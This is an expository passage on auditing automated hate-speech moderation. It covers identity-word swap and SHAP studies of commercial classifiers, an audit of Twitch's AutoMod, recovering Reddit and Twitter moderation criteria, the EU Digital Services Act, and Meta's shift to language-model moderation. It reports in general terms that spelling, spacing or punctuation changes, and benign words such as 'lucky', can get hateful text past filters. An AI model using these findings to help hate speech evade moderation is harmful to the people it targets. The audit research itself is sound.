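Hartmann and colleagues next replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group and measured the change in score. They used 34 neutral word pairs in 25,738 artificial sentence pairs and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. For a sentence x,

difference = f(x with the dominant group) − f(x with the marginalised group),

so a negative value means that naming the marginalised group raised the hate score. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised it in every sample and on every service. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+", which suggests that the services respond to particular words more than to the group. Words for Latinx people mostly lowered the score slightly.

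The researchers were surprised that Google showed no large difference for Muslims, because it had wrongly flagged so many texts about them. They suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused those errors. Another possibility is that Google's model reacts to mentions of any religion, which a test that swaps one religion for another can't detect. The attributions partly support this, because "Mormon", "Hindu" and "Christians" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false alarms.

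These attributions came from SHAP, which the researchers applied only to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Even so, the analysis took over a million queries, and for two services it took two weeks of continuous requests. Words for groups were prominent in the false alarms of all five services. In the hate speech that the services missed, the influential words were often pleasant ones such as "lucky" and "health".

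Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 mistakes with the SHAP scores highlighted and assigned each a cause. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's false alarms to neutral sentences that merely named a group, compared with 6% of Perspective's. They most often attributed missed texts to implicit hate. Their agreement was moderate (kappa of about 0.6, excluding cases where either was unsure). They also judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful, so the datasets had probably mislabeled some of these texts.

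This exercise doesn't confirm the attributions, because the readers used them to decide the cause. If SHAP highlighted only the word "gay" in an otherwise neutral sentence, they recorded the cause as a reaction to the group's name. SHAP also did poorly when Wang and colleagues tested it against identity-word swaps in other classifiers, so the word swaps are better evidence that these services rely on group names. The attributions mainly helped suggest further tests, such as whether adding "lucky" to a hateful text gets it past a filter.

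### Twitch's AutoMod

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which Twitch streamers use to filter live chat. Posting hate speech as a test could harm readers, so the researchers needed a platform where they could create channels nobody else would see. Among the 43 largest platforms for user content, only Reddit and Twitch met their requirements. They chose Twitch because its filters are highly adjustable and it gives a reason for each block.

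One program posted messages in the isolated channels. A second recorded the messages that appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices of blocked messages, which listed the offending words and a category such as misogyny. The researchers sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025, using more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, so they had to create 30.

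The table shows the results with all four discrimination filters set to maximum. The Implicit Hate Corpus consists of real posts, while people wrote the texts in DynaHate to fool a classifier.

| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked only 22% of the hate overall. Its highest rate was 41%, on DynaHate, but it blocked the same share of harmless messages there, so it did no better than chance at telling the two apart. On SBIC, the researchers counted a message as hateful only if every labeller had found it offensive, and AutoMod still let 81% of the hateful messages through.

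To find out what AutoMod responds to, researchers took 110 offensive, slur-free SBIC messages that it had missed. They replaced each neutral name for a group with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod then blocked all 110. This is strong evidence that AutoMod relies on slurs, because the rest of each message stayed the same. About 90% of the messages it missed contained no swear words, which is also consistent with this.

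This test used only offensive messages, so it could not show whether AutoMod recognises harmless uses of sensitive words. To test that, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering statements. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at the "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The researchers conclude that this blocking contradicts Twitch's exemption for empowering uses.

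AutoMod fails to make the distinction in these statements, but the researchers picked the expressions by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often it blocks harmless messages in general. Across the four datasets, it blocked only 16% of harmless messages. Twitch's exemption also describes what the platform permits, while streamers adjust AutoMod for their own channels, and a streamer who chooses maximum filtering may want a stricter rule than Twitch's. The failure at "some filtering" is harder to excuse. Raising the level of an active filter also had little benefit, catching only about one percentage point more hate.

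Small changes in spelling, spacing or punctuation could defeat the filter. For 50 sensitive expressions, the share that AutoMod blocked fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the kind of change, although it caught nearly every disguised version of the n-word. It also seems to classify each message separately, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones. Unrelated messages are a weak test of context, though, because a human moderator would probably have ignored them too.

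Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice. Most of these contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a separate, undocumented Twitch filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. An auditor can therefore be more confident about whether Twitch blocked a message than about whether AutoMod did.

The audits of Twitch and of the five commercial services both found that moderation tools flag harmless text because it contains certain words and miss hate expressed without them. Both audits used SBIC and ToxiGen, so they are not fully independent. They tested systems from 2024 and early 2025. Shukla and colleagues found that language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod on the same kind of text, though such models have their own problems following a policy.

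### Recovering unwritten criteria from past decisions

Reddit's volunteer moderators offer no query interface, so Kim and colleagues had to recover their criteria from removed comments, using the phrase-scoring models that reacted so strongly to "mod". To train each community's model, the software cuts each comment t into two parts at random, scores them separately with the same BERT model, and adds the scores:

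P(removed | t) = softmax(s(t₁) + s(t₂)),

where s gives one score for "removed" and one for "kept". Each part has to be informative alone, so the trained model can also score an isolated phrase with softmax(s(phrase)). Applying every community's model to the same list of phrases produces a table in which each row is a phrase and each column a community.

With both parts, the models predicted removals almost as well as an ordinary BERT classifier (F1 of 0.80 versus 0.81). Averaging the scores of three-word stretches lowered F1 to 0.69. Short phrases therefore carry much of the signal, but a table of them omits a good deal of what the full models use.

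Some entries in the table suggest criteria that an outsider would not guess from the official rules. In r/Games, a forum about video games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored unusually high, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement of the rule against off-topic posts. Among personal attacks, direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 across communities, while unsolicited advice averaged 0.57 and scored much lower in one of the communities they examined.

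Other entries may reflect how the researchers assembled the data. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept comments come only from October and November 2016. Any subject that people discussed more in the other months will be more common among the removed comments, even if moderators treated it no differently. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56. Kim and colleagues attribute this to users accusing one another of being Russian spies. But Russian interference in the US election was also a major story in the winter of 2016–17, when the data include only removed comments. Comparing removed and kept comments from the same days would show how much of the score remains without the difference in dates.

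In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. Their two best classifiers predicted which countries a tweet was withheld in with an F1 of about 93%. Language models without this training did much worse, with an accuracy of at most 54%.

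The researchers then used SHAP to find the words that most influenced one of the classifiers. For Germany and France, these included references to the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. Neither country had an obvious reason to object to discussion of the hearings, so Twitter had probably withheld entire accounts because of other posts, and these accounts also discussed the hearings. The data record whether an account was withheld, so an auditor could check this by leaving those accounts out. A classifier can also score well just by recognising what an account usually writes about, if tweets from that account appear in both the training and the test data.

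The reasons in this study are also guesses. GPT-4o-mini assigned each withheld tweet a category, such as political, religious or harmful content, without seeing any legal order or request. Three language models also wrote explanations of why a tweet should be moderated, and human raters gave the most helpful model an average of only 3.64 out of 5 for helpfulness. Yadav and colleagues summarise this as "about 72% helpful", but that figure is the average rating divided by five, not the share of explanations that helped. The raters also judged whether an explanation was useful, which does not establish that it was the reason for withholding the tweet. The researchers conclude that the censorship is predictable but "largely unexplained".

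In both studies, the recovered rules describe the data better than they describe the people who made the decisions, but they are still useful as hypotheses. A moderator can say whether mentioning Utah is a reason to remove a comment, and an auditor can check whether the rule predicts decisions from a later period. With AutoMod, by contrast, an auditor can test a suspected word directly by sending the same message with and without it.

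### What the Digital Services Act gives an auditor

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires companies to disclose some information that outsiders cannot observe. The strictest requirements apply to very large platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
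|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation; very large platforms must break accuracy down by EU language | The public |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for each restriction of a user's content | The affected user |
| 24(5) | Copies of those statements, without personal data, for a database | The public |
| 37 and 42 | A yearly independent audit of a very large platform, at its own expense | Regulators, and the public after redactions |
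| 40(3) | On request, an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a very large platform's algorithms | Regulators |
| 40(4) | Data for research on systemic risks from very large platforms | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted |

The public database shows which kinds of rule platforms cite and how often they use automation. It doesn't include the posts, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a rule's fidelity, which requires both the text and the label.

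Accuracy figures are informative only if the reader knows what counts as a mistake. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200. It could report an error rate of 2% of all removals or 40% of appealed removals. Neither figure includes hateful posts that the platform failed to remove or wrongly removed posts whose authors never appealed.

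Vetted researchers could in principle obtain the texts as well as the decisions. The detailed rules for their access took effect in October 2025, but a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create security risks. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Google, as a very large platform, has to give vetted researchers access, but Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, does not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

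No provision expressly requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it names what the classifier relied on. Article 17 comes closest. In its statement of reasons, a company must give the "facts and circumstances relied on" for the decision, say whether it used automated means, and explain why the content breaks the law or the company's terms, all as precisely as reasonably possible. A company that knowingly gave a false reason would seem to violate Article 17.

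But a company could tell a user that an automated system found hate speech in a post, and cite the relevant rule, without knowing that the word "gay" had raised the score. The Act does not require the company to edit the post and check whether the stated reason affected the decision. Regulators can demand more under Article 40(3), and the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for misleading answers to its formal requests for information. Even then, the Act sets no test for whether a description of an algorithm's logic matches what the algorithm does.

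### Meta's move to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long used AI to detect abusive posts and paid contractors such as Accenture to review them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of this work during the next few years. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to restore disabled accounts on appeal, and the content rules would not change.

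Hutchinson (2026) reported in June, in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The 90% in the title seems to refer to reviews, not staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a plan for language models to handle, by the end of the year, more than 90% of the reviews people used to do for some types of content.

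Meta said that in early tests its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In a later statement, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the company said that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

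Employees gave the Guardian a different account in November, saying that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

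Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of decisions concern English posts, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8% on these but rises from 10% to 15% on posts in other languages. The overall rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer mistakes, although speakers of other languages are worse off. The employees see particular failures but can't measure the average. An audited party that supplies its own summary can be selective, and Meta has published an average without the breakdown that would reveal such failures.

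Meta also doesn't say who decided what counted as a mistake in its average, or which model it tested. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model may not hold for the other. The training data reportedly include reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models could learn accidental patterns from them, as the Reddit models did with the word "mod". Meta's regular enforcement reports come out too late to settle the matter quickly. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contain enforcement figures for the second half of 2025, before the wider deployment began.

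The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has changed its position on automated moderation as its use has spread. At the start of the pandemic, York and McSherry (2020) set out three conditions in the title of *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. By July 2026, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) had dropped the condition that it be temporary. In a second part addressed to companies and policymakers, they call for accountability to keep pace with automation. Easy appeals would help auditors as well as users, because each appeal produces a second decision on the same post.

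The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, is preparing guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, the Board asks for public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how companies should explain decisions to users, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board had welcomed Meta's plans in March, partly because language models might explain decisions better and spare people from reviewing disturbing material. It had also warned of bias, invented outputs and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and called for independent oversight.

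The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but on confidential terms, so other researchers may be unable to check the Board's findings. Meta could let them check by offering isolated test accounts, like the channels used in the Twitch audit, and stating which model version and policy text produced each decision. Auditors could then change one word of a post, or have Meta change one clause of the policy, and see whether the decision changes.
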